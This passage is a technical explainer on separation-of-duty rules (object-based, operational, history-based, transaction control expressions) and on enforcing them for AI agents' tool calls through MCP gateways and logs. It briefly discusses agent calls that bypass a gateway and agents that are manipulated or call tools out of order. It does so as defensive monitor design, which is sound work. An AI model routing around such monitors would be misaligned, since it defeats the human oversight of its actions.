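# Separation of duty enforced from the history of actions, and its use with AI agents

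## Separation of duty, histories and agent tool calls

Separation of duty is a rule that no party may complete a sensitive task alone. For example, when a supplier's invoice arrives, someone enters it into the accounts system, someone verifies it by checking that the goods came and that the price is the one agreed, and someone then authorises the payment. One person may not do all three steps. Banks and armed forces have long used the same idea under the name "two-man rule".

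An employee who could enter an invoice, confirm the delivery and make the payment could pay a friend for goods that nobody delivered. If different people must take these steps, the same fraud requires a conspiracy. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, attribute the rule's value to the much higher risk of exposure when a fraud needs two people. The rule also catches honest mistakes. Nothing inside an accounts system can show whether the goods on an invoice really arrived, but a second person can check the loading bay.

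People who agree to cheat together can still defeat the rule, and their frauds tend to be large. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $55,000 for a single perpetrator and $324,000 for three or more. The difference suggests how much is at stake when the separated parties cooperate, but it doesn't measure the value of separation of duty, because larger schemes may simply need more people.

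In computer security, separation of duty goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder, who called it separation of privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). In 1987, Clark and Wilson made it one of their two main defences against fraud and error in commercial data.

### The invoice example and its vocabulary

Nash and Poland's 1990 paper *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* describes a purchasing department in which data entry clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. Suppose the department has two open invoices, numbered 17 and 18, and Ana, Ben and Cho work on them.

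A *principal* is an identity that the accounts system can authenticate, such as Ana's user account or an AI agent's credential. Each principal has an *accountable party*, the person or organisation that controls it and answers for it. In the simplest case, Ana, Ben and Cho are three employees with one account each. But one employee may have two accounts, and one company may run fifty agents, each with its own credential. Simon and Zurko point out that duties have to be separate between users, not merely between principals, although a computer authenticates only principals.

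A *role* is a set of permissions for a job, such as clerk or supervisor. An *object* is the particular thing that someone acts on, so invoices 17 and 18 are separate objects. An *event* is a record of one action, including the principal, action, object, time and outcome. The *monitor* is the component that allows or refuses each request before it runs, and the *history* is the set of past events it may use when applying a rule to a request.

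Simon and Zurko represent the history as a three-dimensional grid of yes-or-no entries, with principals along one side, actions along another and objects along the third. With three principals, three actions and two invoices, the grid has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cells. The cell for Ana, "enter" and invoice 17 changes to yes once Ana has entered that invoice. The grid is compact, but it doesn't record times or outcomes. A list of events records both, which a monitor needs if steps must happen in a fixed order or can fail.

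### Two rules that ignore the past

The simplest form of separation of duty, *static separation*, needs no history. It forbids anyone from holding two conflicting roles. If the clerk and supervisor roles conflict, the system will not let an administrator give Ana both.

*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, states the aim more exactly. If a task needs the permissions p₁, …, pₙ and should require the cooperation of at least k users, the system is safe when no k − 1 users together hold all n permissions. For example, if a task needs the permissions to enter, verify and authorise, the system is unsafe for k = 2 if any one user holds all three, and for k = 3 if any two users hold all three between them.

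Keeping two roles apart is only a means to that end, and it can miss. If an administrator attaches all three permissions to the supervisor role, Cho can pay an invoice alone without ever needing a second role. Designers nonetheless have a reason to prefer checks on roles. Li and colleagues prove that testing the general condition is coNP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as the system and k grow, whereas checking each user's roles against a list of forbidden combinations is quick. (For k = 2 the general condition is easy too, because the system can go through the users one at a time.)

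Static separation is too strict for a working office. Nash and Poland observe that a purchasing officer with time to spare will enter invoices when the paperwork piles up, and that a supervisor may personally verify a complicated one. But an officer never verifies an invoice that the same officer entered. A ban on holding two roles cannot express this rule, which only forbids one person from taking both actions on the same invoice.

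Static separation is also too loose. On Monday Ana is a clerk and enters invoice 17. That evening an administrator replaces her clerk role with the supervisor role. On Tuesday she authorises payment of invoice 17. She never held both roles at once, so a check of current roles finds nothing wrong. Li and colleagues give the same case with a user called Bob, who orders goods, loses the permission to order and then gains the permission to pay for them. They suggest either clearing every open task that involves a permission before taking it from someone, or treating those tasks specially, for example by keeping a history for them.

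As Simon and Zurko word it, static separation forbids one person from *ever* performing both roles, which would rule out the promotion. But a system can enforce this only if it keeps a record of the roles Ana used to hold.

*Simple dynamic separation* lets Ana hold both the clerk and supervisor roles but forbids her to use them at the same time. This works better in a small office, where people cover for one another, but it makes Ana's fraud easier because she no longer needs the promotion. She can log in as a clerk on Monday, enter invoice 17 and log out, then log in as a supervisor on Tuesday and authorise it.

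Simon and Zurko mention this gap briefly. Li and colleagues go further and argue that simple dynamic separation does not enforce separation of duty at all. In the systems they consider, each login session belongs to one user. A task that needs two users must therefore span at least two sessions, and a limit within each session does not restrict what one user does across several. They see the rule as serving least privilege instead, the principle that people should work with no more power than the current job requires. This limits the damage from a slip or a malicious program, but it does not stop Ana from completing the task alone over separate sessions.

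A user who entered invoice 17 should not be able to authorise it, but that entry is no reason to stop her from authorising invoice 18 if someone else entered it. Finer rules, such as object-based and history-based separation of duty, depend on past actions like these, so a monitor can apply them only if it has a reliable record of them.

### Tool calls and gateways

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next. The model can act on the accounts system only through *tool calls*, which are requests to run an outside function with named arguments. The software around the model passes each request on and brings back the result.

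Many agents make their calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. When the MCP project released a new version on 28 July, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In MCP, the application that uses the model is the host. The host runs clients, which connect to servers that offer the tools (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026).

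In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool call has two main parts, the tool's name and its arguments. To enter invoice 17, an agent might call `enter_invoice` with `invoice_id` set to 17. The server returns content and a flag, `isError`, that indicates whether the tool failed.

The July version removed sessions from the protocol, so a server can no longer use the connection to relate one call to the next. A server that runs a shopping basket, for instance, has to return a basket number and rely on the model to include it in later calls. This matters less for separation of duty, because an invoice number already links the calls about one invoice. But the record of what happened to invoice 17 has to be kept outside the protocol.

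One candidate location for a monitor is a *gateway*, a server that an agent's tool calls pass through on their way to the tools. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a gateway as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* announced policy checks for it in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the gateway intercepts every call that an agent sends through it, and a policy engine tests the call against the customer's rules before the tool can run. Because the test happens outside the agent's own code, it still applies when the agent has misread its instructions or an attacker has manipulated it.

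This holds only for calls that go through the gateway. AWS warns customers who put a gateway in front of a hosted agent that the gateway is useful only if callers cannot reach the agent directly, and advises them to refuse every identity except the gateway's. The accounts system needs the same protection, because if Ana's agent can reach it another way, the agent can enter invoice 17 without the gateway handling the call.

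### One call as an event

Suppose now that Ana is the credential of an agent, and that the agent enters invoice 17 on Monday morning. The call yields this event:

| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Ana | The credential that accompanies the call |
| Action | Enter | The tool name, `enter_invoice` |
| Object | Invoice 17 | The argument `invoice_id` |
| Time | Monday, 10:02 | The clock of the component that writes the log |
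| Outcome | Succeeded | The monitor's decision and the tool's result |

Every row has caveats. The client name in an MCP request identifies the software ("my-app" in the project's example), not the principal. AWS's gateway takes the principal from the credential.

The object is harder to identify. AWS's *Schema constraints* describes a policy language for the AWS gateway in which each tool is an action and the resource is the gateway itself. Invoice 17 is therefore not the resource, and a rule about it has to take the invoice number from the tool's input. MCP's new version puts the tool name in an HTTP header, so a gateway can read it without opening the request body. That is enough for a rule that Ana may never call the payment tool. A rule about invoice 17 also needs the argument, so the gateway must read the body unless the tool's designer has marked the invoice number for copying into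 a header, as the protocol allows. If `enter_invoice` creates the invoice record and assigns its number, the number will appear only in the result.

The outcome of a call can also be misread. In the sample responses in AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, a call that the policy engine has refused comes back with `isError` set to true. A tool that ran and failed sets the same flag. Neither should go into the history as an invoice that Ana entered, but an auditor would want to tell them apart and couldn't do so from the flag alone. MCP also has a result meaning that the tool needs more input. The client then repeats the call with the missing answers under a new request number, so one action can leave two requests in a log.

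A log can record every tool call and still lack the fields needed to enforce separation of duty. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of the open standard OpenTelemetry for recording what software does, lists the attributes to record when an agent runs a tool. It recommends the tool's name and, where available, an identifier for the call. It makes the arguments and result optional, warning that they may contain sensitive information, and has no attribute for the principal. A log with only the recommended fields could record that an agent called `enter_invoice` at 10:02 on Monday but omit both Ana and invoice 17, so a monitor reading it on Tuesday would have no grounds to refuse her.

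Operators can close these particular gaps through configuration, by turning on the logging of arguments and adding the principal. The larger question is whether logs of tool calls make rules about past actions enforceable, and with how much overhead. That depends on whether the log is complete and shows any tampering, and on whether Ana, Ben and Cho still answer to different parties once they are agents.

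## Object-based, operational and history-based separation of duty compared

Static separation would stop Ana from ever covering for a supervisor, while simple dynamic separation would let her enter invoice 17 on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. In the 1990s, researchers proposed three rules that fit office work better. Nash and Poland's *object-based* rule bars anyone from taking two different steps on the same invoice. The *operational* rule of Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn (1995) bars anyone from holding the permissions for every step of the task. Simon and Zurko's *history-based* rule lets one person hold all those permissions but not use all of them on the same invoice.

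Simon and Zurko sort the rules into two families. *Strong exclusion* is their name for static separation. *Weak exclusion* covers everything looser, including simple dynamic separation and the three rules above. They also distinguish constraints that apply when an administrator puts someone in a role (membership), when that person starts acting in it (activation), or when the person uses it on a particular object (use). The two classifications don't fully match. Simon and Zurko describe weak exclusion as control over activation and use, but they include operational separation in it, and an administrator can determine whether that rule holds from the membership of roles and the actions attached to them.

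### The three definitions

Let H be the history, where (p, a, o) ∈ H means principal p has successfully performed action a on object o. Done(p, o) is the set of actions p has performed on o, and Perm(p) is the set of actions p's roles permit. T is the set of actions in the task, here {enter, verify, authorise}. For now, each principal belongs to a different person. Under all three rules, the monitor also refuses any action outside Perm(p).

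**Object-based.** Nash and Poland let a user carry out a transaction on a data item if the user has authority for that type of transaction and has executed no other transaction on the item. So the monitor allows p to perform a on o exactly when

Done(p, o) ⊆ {a}

In words, p has done nothing to o so far, except perhaps a itself. Simon and Zurko paraphrase the rule more strictly, saying that users may not act on anything they have acted on before, which means Done(p, o) = ∅. The two versions differ when someone has to repeat a step. If the supplier corrects the price on invoice 17 after Ben has verified it, Ben may verify it again under the original rule but not under the paraphrase. In a later example about tellers and auditors, Simon and Zurko use a third, looser version, in which a user may perform several teller's actions on one object and loses only the right to perform an auditor's actions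 on it.

**Operational.** Ferraiolo and colleagues start from a business function, such as paying an invoice, and the set of operations that it needs. No single user may be able to perform all of them. For every principal p, then,

T ⊈ Perm(p)

This condition does not use the history H. Simon and Zurko noticed that the formula in the 1995 paper is weaker than the paper's prose. The formula only prevents a single *role* from containing every permission in T, so Ana could still collect them all from two roles. The condition above follows the prose, which assumes that the roles have no members in common.

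Jansen corrected the formula in a 1998 NIST report, *A Revised Model for Role-Based Access Control*. In Jansen's version, an administrator bundles operations into permissions, declares certain permissions mutually exclusive, and checks for conflicts across all of a user's roles. For the invoice task, the bundles could be enter-and-verify, enter-and-authorise, and verify-and-authorise, with nobody holding more than one. Jansen still left operational separation off a list of core features for role-based systems because its definition varied from model to model.

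**History-based.** Simon and Zurko thought that the object-based and operational rules each blocked legitimate work, and combined them. A person may hold every permission in T but may not perform every action in T on the same object. The monitor allows p to perform a on o exactly when

T ⊈ Done(p, o) ∪ {a}

This condition has the same form as the operational one, but it considers the actions p has performed on one object instead of the actions p could perform on any object.

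Their definition also covers a collection of objects, and Done must then include p's actions on every object in the collection. Suppose a purchase produces two separate records, a delivery note and an invoice, and the whole task is to confirm the delivery and pay the invoice. Under the object-based rule, Ana could do both because she would act only once on each record. If the company treats the two records as one collection, the history-based rule stops her from doing both.

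### The same requests under each rule

Suppose Ben has entered invoice 18 and Cho has verified it. Under the object-based and history-based rules, Ana can hold all three permissions. The operational rule forbids that, so the table shows the two cases in which she holds the permission to enter and one other.

| Ana's past actions and her request | Object-based | Operational: Ana may enter and verify | Operational: Ana may enter and authorise | History-based |
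|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered 17, asks to authorise 18 | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Entered 17, asks to verify 17 | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| Entered and verified 17, asks to authorise 17 | Refuse | Refuse | Cannot arise | Refuse |

(Under the object-based rule Ana should never reach the last row, because the monitor would have refused her when she asked to verify 17.)

The answers in the two operational columns depend only on Ana's permissions, so the monitor would give the same answers even if someone deleted the whole history. This is an advantage where logs are poor, because a missing record cannot cause a wrong decision. A company could therefore apply operational separation to AI agents without logging their tool calls.

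Operational separation has the same gap as static separation when someone changes jobs partway through a task. If Ana enters and verifies invoice 17, then swaps her permission to enter for permission to authorise, she can pay the invoice without ever holding all three permissions at once. Under the history-based rule, the monitor would refuse the payment.

The history-based rule has a different weakness, shown in the second row. Read literally, it lets Ana take two of the three steps on invoice 17. The object-based rule requires a different person for each step, so three people must handle each invoice, while the history-based rule requires only two people, however long the task is. The two rules agree for a two-step task if no other actions on the object come into play, but the history-based rule is weaker for longer tasks. It allows everything the object-based rule allows, because if Done(p,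 o) contains nothing except perhaps a, adding a leaves a set with one member, which cannot contain the whole of T.

This weakness can let a fraud through. Suppose Ana's friend posts a bill for goods that never came. Ben enters it as invoice 17 in good faith, because his job is only to copy what is on the paper. Ana then records that the goods arrived and authorises the payment. She has performed only two of the three actions, so she has not broken the history-based rule. Two people took part, but Ana, who committed the fraud, was the only one in a position to notice it. Nash and Poland say that in real purchasing departments a supervisor who verified an invoice is never allowed to authorise it as well.

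Simon and Zurko's examples avoid the problem. Their simplest example has two steps, creating a purchase order and approving it, so the literal rule is strong enough. In a longer example, they list which actions conflict instead of relying on the general definition. Anyone who applies history-based separation to a task of three or more steps should also list the conflicting actions.

### Legitimate work that each rule blocks

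The object-based rule is hardest on small teams. An office with two employees could never finish an invoice. Nash and Poland point out that even in a larger office, the only person present at lunchtime with authority for the next step may already have acted on the object. They expect staff to get round the rule in such cases, for example by borrowing a password.

Their remedy is to let a second person redo the earlier step. Suppose Ana entered invoice 17 and is now the only supervisor in the building. Ben enters the same details again and takes over responsibility for them. Ana can then authorise the invoice. This works only if the monitor treats Ben's entry as replacing hers. In a log that nobody can edit, Ana's original event remains, so Done(Ana, 17) still contains "enter" and the simple formula would still bar her.

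The object-based rule also forbids some harmless actions. Simon and Zurko describe purchase orders that one person must create and two others must approve before anyone ships the goods. They see no reason to stop the creator or an approver from also shipping the goods, because three people have already taken part. On their strict reading of the object-based rule, the company would need a fourth person to do it.

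The operational rule blocks work on unrelated objects. Ana cannot enter invoice 17, verify invoice 18 and also authorise invoice 19, even if other people do all the remaining steps. A company with two employees has to divide the steps in advance, for example by having Ana enter and verify invoices and Ben authorise them. If Ben is ill, nobody can pay a supplier. Under the history-based rule, Ana and Ben can both hold every permission, but each invoice still needs both of them.

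The history-based rule blocks the least of the three. It still applies to trivial purchases, which a company might happily let one person handle alone, and it can refuse a request late in the task. If Ana is the only supervisor and the clerks are busy, the monitor will let her enter and verify invoice 17, then refuse to let her authorise it, even though nobody else can. The invoice is stuck until someone else redoes her work or gains permission to authorise it. To avoid this, Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri proposed that the system work out every sequence of steps that could still finish the task and allow a request only if it belongs to one of them. Crampton (2003), in *Specifying and Enforcing Constraints in Role-Based Access Control*, doubts that this would work in large applications.

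### Rules about order

None of the three conditions requires any step to happen. If Ben enters invoice 20 and nobody verifies it, Ana may authorise payment under all three as long as she has the permission. To prevent this, the company needs a rule that one action must come before another, which Simon and Zurko call *order-dependent*. For example, p may authorise o only if (q, verify, o) ∈ H for some other principal q. Simon and Zurko add such a rule to their purchasing example so that an approver cannot make up an order and approve it.

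An *order-independent* rule requires several actions but allows them in any order. Nash and Poland give the example of the RGL250, a hand-held device that banks used to authenticate payment instructions. Several thousand were in use. A clerk typed in an instruction, and one officer from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team had to approve it, in either order, before the device would produce the authentication code. An instruction was therefore in one of four states: unauthorised, approved by Green only, approved by Yellow only, or fully authorised.

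Many policies mix the two kinds. In Simon and Zurko's longer purchasing example, creation comes first, the two approvals follow in either order, and shipping comes last. In terms of the history:

- p may approve o if someone other than p has created o and p has not already approved it.
- p may ship o if someone has created o and at least two different principals have approved it.

The monitor now has to count the people who have approved, because "approve" must happen twice and a set of actions does not record repeats. It must also check that p has not already approved. Nash and Poland's object-based condition only bars p from performing two *different* actions, so by itself it would let Cho give both approvals.

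A small change in a condition's wording can change who may authorise an invoice. Suppose Ana enters invoice 17 and Ben later re-enters it so that she can authorise it. Ana then meets the condition "someone other than Ana has entered the invoice" but fails the condition "Ana has never entered it". A company that wants to allow re-signing can therefore use the first wording and leave its log unchanged.

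Crampton argues that separation of duty should not include rules about order, because the application already contains the life cycle of each object. Crampton's example is a financial program, which is unlikely to issue a cheque that nobody has raised. The example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because a cheque does not exist until somebody raises it, whereas software can pay an existing invoice that nobody has verified unless a programmer has added a check. The concern is greater for AI agents, because an agent with separate tools for verifying and paying can call them in any order unless the payment tool or the monitor checks that verification has taken place.

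### Gligor and colleagues, and the limits of a snapshot

The several versions of the object-based rule show how ambiguous informal definitions can be. To remove this ambiguity, Gligor, Gavrila and Ferraiolo formally defined a wide range of separation-of-duty properties in *On the formal definition of separation-of-duty policies and their composition* (1998), and established how the properties relate to one another within a model of role-based access control.

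In *The RSL99 Language for Role-Based Separation of Duty Constraints*, Ahn and Sandhu describe this work as a formal version of Simon and Zurko's classification, written in first-order predicate logic (the logic of "for all" and "there exists"). They find it hard to read and criticise it for having no rules about what a user may do within a single login session and for not dealing with role hierarchies, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of junior ones. A supervisor may then have all of a clerk's permissions without appearing on the list of clerks, so checking only role names can miss the conflict.

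Ahn and Sandhu's own language can express conflicts between permissions as well as between roles, which catches cases where two conflicting permissions are put in one role. It can also express conflicts between users, such as when a company decides that members of the same family must not prepare and approve the same purchase order. However, each statement describes the system at one moment. The language has no variable for time, so it cannot refer to what Ana did on Monday.

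Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr show that the standard role-based model cannot express the object-based rule, and propose adding a history of executed actions to the model. They then specify the order of steps in temporal logic, which has operators for "before" and "after".

### Crampton's bad sets

Crampton thought that the existing languages had made separation of duty look complicated, and writes that it "is not a complicated concept!" In Crampton's scheme, a designer only has to list the "bad sets", which are combinations of events that must never all occur.

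A constraint consists of a scope, a constraint set and a context. The scope is whom or what the constraint applies to, such as all users, U. The constraint set lists the items that conflict. The context is *static*, *dynamic* or *historical*, depending on whether the system should check what people are assigned, what they are using now, or what they have done. For example, (U, {raise cheque, issue cheque}, historical) means that no user may ever both raise and issue the same cheque. For Ana, the bad set is {(Ana, raise), (Ana, issue)}, and every other user has a similar one.

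A permission in this scheme is a pair of an object and an action, such as (invoice 17, verify). Designers can also write a constraint for a whole type of object, and the system then applies it to each new invoice separately. The three rules come out as follows:

| Rule | Constraints | Fewest people who can complete an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | (U, {enter, verify, authorise}, static) | 2 |
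| History-based | (U, {enter, verify, authorise}, historical) | 2 |
| Object-based | (U, {enter, verify}, historical), (U, {enter, authorise}, historical) and (U, {verify, authorise}, historical) | 3 |

The operational and history-based rules differ only in their context. The object-based rule needs a separate constraint for every pair of actions, or n(n − 1)/2 constraints for a task of n steps.

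The notation also makes it easy to choose a rule in between. Nash and Poland's list of what never happens in a purchasing department mentions only two combinations, entering with verifying and verifying with authorising. A company could adopt those two constraints and drop the one on entering and authorising. Ana could then enter and pay invoice 17 as long as Ben verified it. Two employees could run the office, and Ana could no longer get a false invoice paid unless Ben helped her or his check failed.

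(Crampton's paper has its own heading for "object-based" separation of duty, but there it means that nobody may access both of two conflicting objects. A consultant who has read one bank's confidential file, for instance, may not read a rival's. Nash and Poland's rule concerns two actions on a *single* object.)

Crampton also found that the word "historical" is ambiguous when the conflict is between roles. It could mean that a user who has ever been a member of the clerk role may never become a supervisor, or only that a user who has ever *acted* as a clerk may never act as a supervisor. Crampton chooses the second meaning as more useful in practice. It allows an employee who held the clerk role for a year but never used it to work as a supervisor.

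The scheme cannot express a constraint on two users taken together. Suppose Ana and Ben are married, and the company wants to stop either of them from authorising an invoice the other entered. The bad sets would have to include {(Ana, enter), (Ben, authorise)}, but Crampton's definition only builds bad sets for one user at a time. Crampton suggests that adding a fourth part to the constraint could fix this. The same problem arises when one company controls two agents.

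Crampton enforces historical constraints by giving each user a blacklist instead of keeping a full history. Under the constraint on entering and verifying, when Ana enters invoice 17, the monitor adds "verify 17" to her blacklist and refuses her if she then asks to verify the invoice. When Ben verifies it, both actions are complete, so the monitor can delete the item from Ana's list. Crampton believes that consulting a complete record at every request would be too slow in a large system, but gives no measurements.

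Blacklists of this kind work only for constraints on two actions. Under the history-based rule for the whole invoice task, Ana may take one more step after entering invoice 17. That step could be verifying or authorising, so there is no way to tell in advance which to blacklist. Blacklisting both would enforce the object-based rule instead. Crampton suggests that the monitor could store both remaining actions and start refusing only when one is left, but does not develop the idea. With plain blacklists, the stricter object-based rule is therefore easier to enforce.

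Deleting items from a blacklist is safe only if each step happens once. If the supplier corrects invoice 17 after Ben has verified it, someone has to verify it again. "Verify 17" is no longer on Ana's blacklist, so the monitor would let her verify an invoice she entered. Blacklists also help little when a company adopts a new rule while invoices are open, because they list only what the old rules prohibited. With a full history, the monitor could still look up who entered the invoice.

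## Transaction control expressions: keeping the history on the object

Crampton's blacklists save the monitor from searching a long log, but they discard facts that a company may need later. Storing each object's history with the object also keeps the search short. Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, proposed attaching a *transaction control expression* to every object. The expression starts as a list of the steps allowed on the object, with the role needed for each. As people carry out the steps, their names replace the roles, and the list becomes a history.

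Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, refined the idea and compared it to paperwork. A paper form carries the signatures of everyone who has handled it, where the next person can see them. A database usually stores a record separately from the log of changes to it, so Sandhu proposed putting the relevant part of the log back into the record.

### The cheque voucher

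In Sandhu's example, a company issues a cheque in three steps. A clerk prepares a voucher and assigns it to an account, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque, which debits the account. The expression is:

```
prepare • clerk;
approve • supervisor;
issue • clerk;
```

Each line gives a step and the role that may perform it, and the semicolons fix the order. A further rule applies to every expression, although it has no symbol: each step needs a different person. Suppose Tom and Harry are clerks and Dick is a supervisor. The expression then changes as follows:

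| Step | At the start | Tom has prepared | Dick has approved | Harry has issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prepare | clerk | Tom | Tom | Tom |
| approve | supervisor | supervisor | Dick | Dick |
| issue | clerk | clerk | clerk | Harry |

If Tom asks to issue the cheque after Dick has approved it, the system refuses. Tom has the right role and the step is the next one due, but his name is already on the voucher. He can still issue a cheque for a voucher that another clerk prepared.

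More generally, let the steps be a₁, …, aₙ, and suppose that users u₁, …, uₖ have completed the first k. The monitor allows p to perform a exactly when

a = aₖ₊₁, p has the role for that step, and p ∉ {u₁, …, uₖ}

This is the object-based rule with a fixed order added. The monitor needs only the voucher and the user's role to apply it, no matter how many other vouchers the company has processed.

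Clark and Wilson thought rules of this kind were so hard to enforce that any standard for commercial systems should make them optional. Sandhu disagreed. Offices need supervisors to cover for clerks, and Sandhu warns that this is extremely dangerous if nothing stops a supervisor from then approving a voucher they handled while covering.

### Votes, anchors and free steps

Some vouchers need several approvals. A company could write the approval line three times, but then the supervisors would have to act one after another, as they do when a single sheet of paper goes from desk to desk. Sandhu's notation lets them act in any order by counting votes:

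```
3: approve • manager = 2, supervisor = 1;
```

The number before the colon is the number of votes required, and the number after each role is the weight of its vote. Three supervisors, or a manager and one supervisor, can approve this voucher. Two managers can also approve it, because their four votes exceed the minimum of three. All the voters must be different people, and the next step opens as soon as the total reaches three.

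Votes can also let one role cover for another when staff are absent. The line `1: prepare • clerk = 1, supervisor = 1;` lets either a clerk or a supervisor prepare the voucher. Nash and Poland pointed out this use, which Sandhu appeared not to have considered. Sandhu accepted it but thought it more convenient to declare once, for the whole system, that a supervisor may do whatever a clerk may.

Kandala and Sandhu (2000), in *Extending the BFA Workflow Authorization Model to Express Weighted Voting*, tried to rewrite transaction control expressions in the more general model of Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri, and succeeded for everything except weighted voting. The model fixes in advance how many times a step must run, but under weighted voting that number depends on who votes. Kandala and Sandhu conjectured that the model has no straightforward way to express this, and extended it to do so.

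Votes also cannot express some approval rules. The RGL250 bank device needed one Green officer and one Yellow officer, but the line `2: approve • green = 1, yellow = 1;` would also accept two Green officers, because it adds up weights regardless of which role they came from.

Sometimes the same person *should* act twice. Ammann and Sandhu (1992), in *Implementing Transaction Control Expressions by Checking for Absence of Access Rights*, give the example of a purchase order. A project leader asks for some goods, a clerk draws up the order and a purchasing manager approves it. The project leader then confirms that the order is still what the project needs, and a clerk issues it. Under the usual rule a second project leader would have to confirm it, which would defeat the purpose. An *anchor*, written as an arrow and a label, marks the steps that one person must perform:

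```
requisition • leader ↓x;
prepare • clerk;
approve • manager;
agree • leader ↓x;
issue • clerk;
```

If the manager had to approve the order again after the project leader agreed, both of the manager's steps would carry a second label, ↓y.

Kandala and Sandhu added *free steps*, marked †, which are exempt from the different-person rule. They say that with `approve • supervisor †`, a supervisor covering for a clerk may both prepare and approve a voucher, or both approve it and issue the cheque, but may not do all three. However, the formal rules they list for the example still stop an approver from issuing the cheque. Nash and Poland had already noticed the need for something similar, because the RGL250 did not require the clerk who typed in a payment to log in.

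Even with free steps, the notation cannot express the policy that Ana may enter and pay invoice 17 as long as Ben verifies it, though this is easy to write with Crampton's lists. An anchor would require Ana to do both steps instead of just allowing it, and making "enter" a free step would also let her verify her own entry.

### Vouchers and accounts

A voucher is what Sandhu calls a *transient* object. It passes through a few steps, a dozen or so at most, and then goes into an archive, so the system can reserve a fixed amount of space for its whole history. Most of that history is information the voucher ought to hold anyway, as a paper one would.

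An account is a *persistent* object, with no limit on the number of debits and credits it may receive. Sandhu writes its expression as:

```
create • supervisor;
{ debit • clerk + credit • clerk };
close • supervisor;
```

The braces mean the step may repeat any number of times, and the plus sign marks a choice each time. An object is defined as persistent if its expression contains repetition.

An account cannot store its whole history in a fixed amount of space. The different-person rule would make no sense for an account either, because an account may have hundreds of entries, and a company with only a few dozen clerks would soon run out if every entry needed a new one.

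Sandhu solves this by not letting users debit or credit accounts directly. An account changes only as a side effect of a step on a transient object, such as issuing the cheque for a voucher. Each debit has already passed the separation-of-duty check on its voucher, so the account does not have to repeat it. The account records names only for the steps that happen once, which are creating and closing it. If Dick creates the account, his name replaces "supervisor" on the first line of its expression, and a different supervisor, say Jerry, must close it. Debits and credits leave the expression unchanged.

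A monitor can also use the names on an account to restrict who handles its vouchers. Dick should not approve payments from an account he created, since he could have set it up for that purpose. His name is on the account, so the monitor can look it up when he asks to approve a voucher. The notation has no symbol for this rule, so a designer has to add it separately.

Such a short history cannot support rules that cover many vouchers at once. Tom and Harry could each issue the cheques that the other prepared, and every voucher would look correct. A company would need a longer record to limit how often the same two clerks work together on one account.

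### Nash and Poland's label

Nash and Poland proposed a simpler way to store the same kind of history. Each object has a security label with one field for every type of transaction in the system. A field contains the name of the user who performed that transaction, or one of two markers, "not yet executed" and "not permitted". After Ana has entered invoice 17, its label might be:

| Transaction type | Field |
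|---|---|
| Enter | Ana |
| Verify | Not yet executed |
| Authorise | Not yet executed |
| Close account | Not permitted |

When Ben asks to verify the invoice, the monitor checks that he has authority to verify, that the label permits verification, and that his name is not in any other field. It can also enforce the order of steps by requiring that the "enter" field already contain a name. If a company has two ways to process an invoice, starting one can change the fields for the other to "not permitted".

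Nash and Poland report that this approach was very effective in practice and added little to the size of the protected data or the time to check a request. They give no measurements, but a label with 20 transaction types and 16 bytes for each name takes 320 bytes, which supports their claim about storage. The approach relies on a business having fairly few types of transaction, which they say is normal.

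A label holds less information than an expression. It has one field per type, so it cannot record two approvals unless the designer treats "first approval" and "second approval" as different types. If a correction makes an earlier step invalid, the monitor resets that step's field to "not yet executed" so that someone has to do it again, and this erases the name of the person who did it before.

This can go wrong when a correction is only partial. Suppose Ana enters invoice 17 with a friend's bank details. The supplier then sends a new price, the monitor resets the "enter" field, and Ben types in the price without looking at the rest. The label now shows Ben as the person who entered the invoice, so Ana can verify bank details she entered herself. Nash and Poland warn in general terms that designers must understand how transactions affect one another, or a valid but unusual label may lead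 to an invalid one. Here the designer could make Ben confirm every field, or keep Ana's name on the label until he has.

### Re-signing when staff are absent

Nash and Poland's re-signing is one form of what Sandhu calls *substitution of attribution*, in which a clerk takes over a step that a supervisor has done, so that the supervisor can approve the result. Substitution can work in three ways, and Sandhu wanted systems to support all three.

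The first is to void the voucher and start again. This is simple for a short form but may be impossible if another department did some of the earlier work. The second is re-signing, in which the clerk repeats only the latest step. To be able to undo that step, the system must keep the recovery data until the next step is complete. The third leaves the supervisor's data in place and changes only the name beside it.

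These choices affect what a name in the history means. On a fresh voucher, the name belongs to the person who did the work, but after the third kind of substitution it belongs to someone who has accepted responsibility for another person's work. That may be enough if the clerk reads the voucher carefully. But a dishonest supervisor could prepare a false voucher, ask a busy clerk to take it over and then approve it. The voucher would show two names, though only the supervisor had looked at it.

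Nash and Poland compare re-signing to crossing out a signature on a document. On paper, the old signature stays visible to the next person who handles the form. In Sandhu's version, the old name moves to a separate audit trail, which an auditor can read but the monitor no longer checks. A system could instead keep both names on the object, such as "prepared by Dick, taken over by Tom". The monitor would apply the different-person rule to Tom, and the clerk who issues the cheque could see that Dick had both prepared and approved the voucher.

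### Ammann and Sandhu's implementation

Ammann and Sandhu worked out how to enforce the expressions with an *access matrix*, the standard table of permissions in computer security. It has a row for each user and a column for each object, and each cell lists the user's rights over the object. Ammann and Sandhu also use these rights to record what has happened so far. A right such as *approve* means that the step is in progress, and the same right with a prime mark, *approve′*, means that it is complete.

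The voucher V has a row of its own as well as a column. The cell where they meet, [V, V], works like a bookmark and holds the last completed step. Each line of the expression becomes a pair of commands, one to begin the step and one to complete it:

| Command | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
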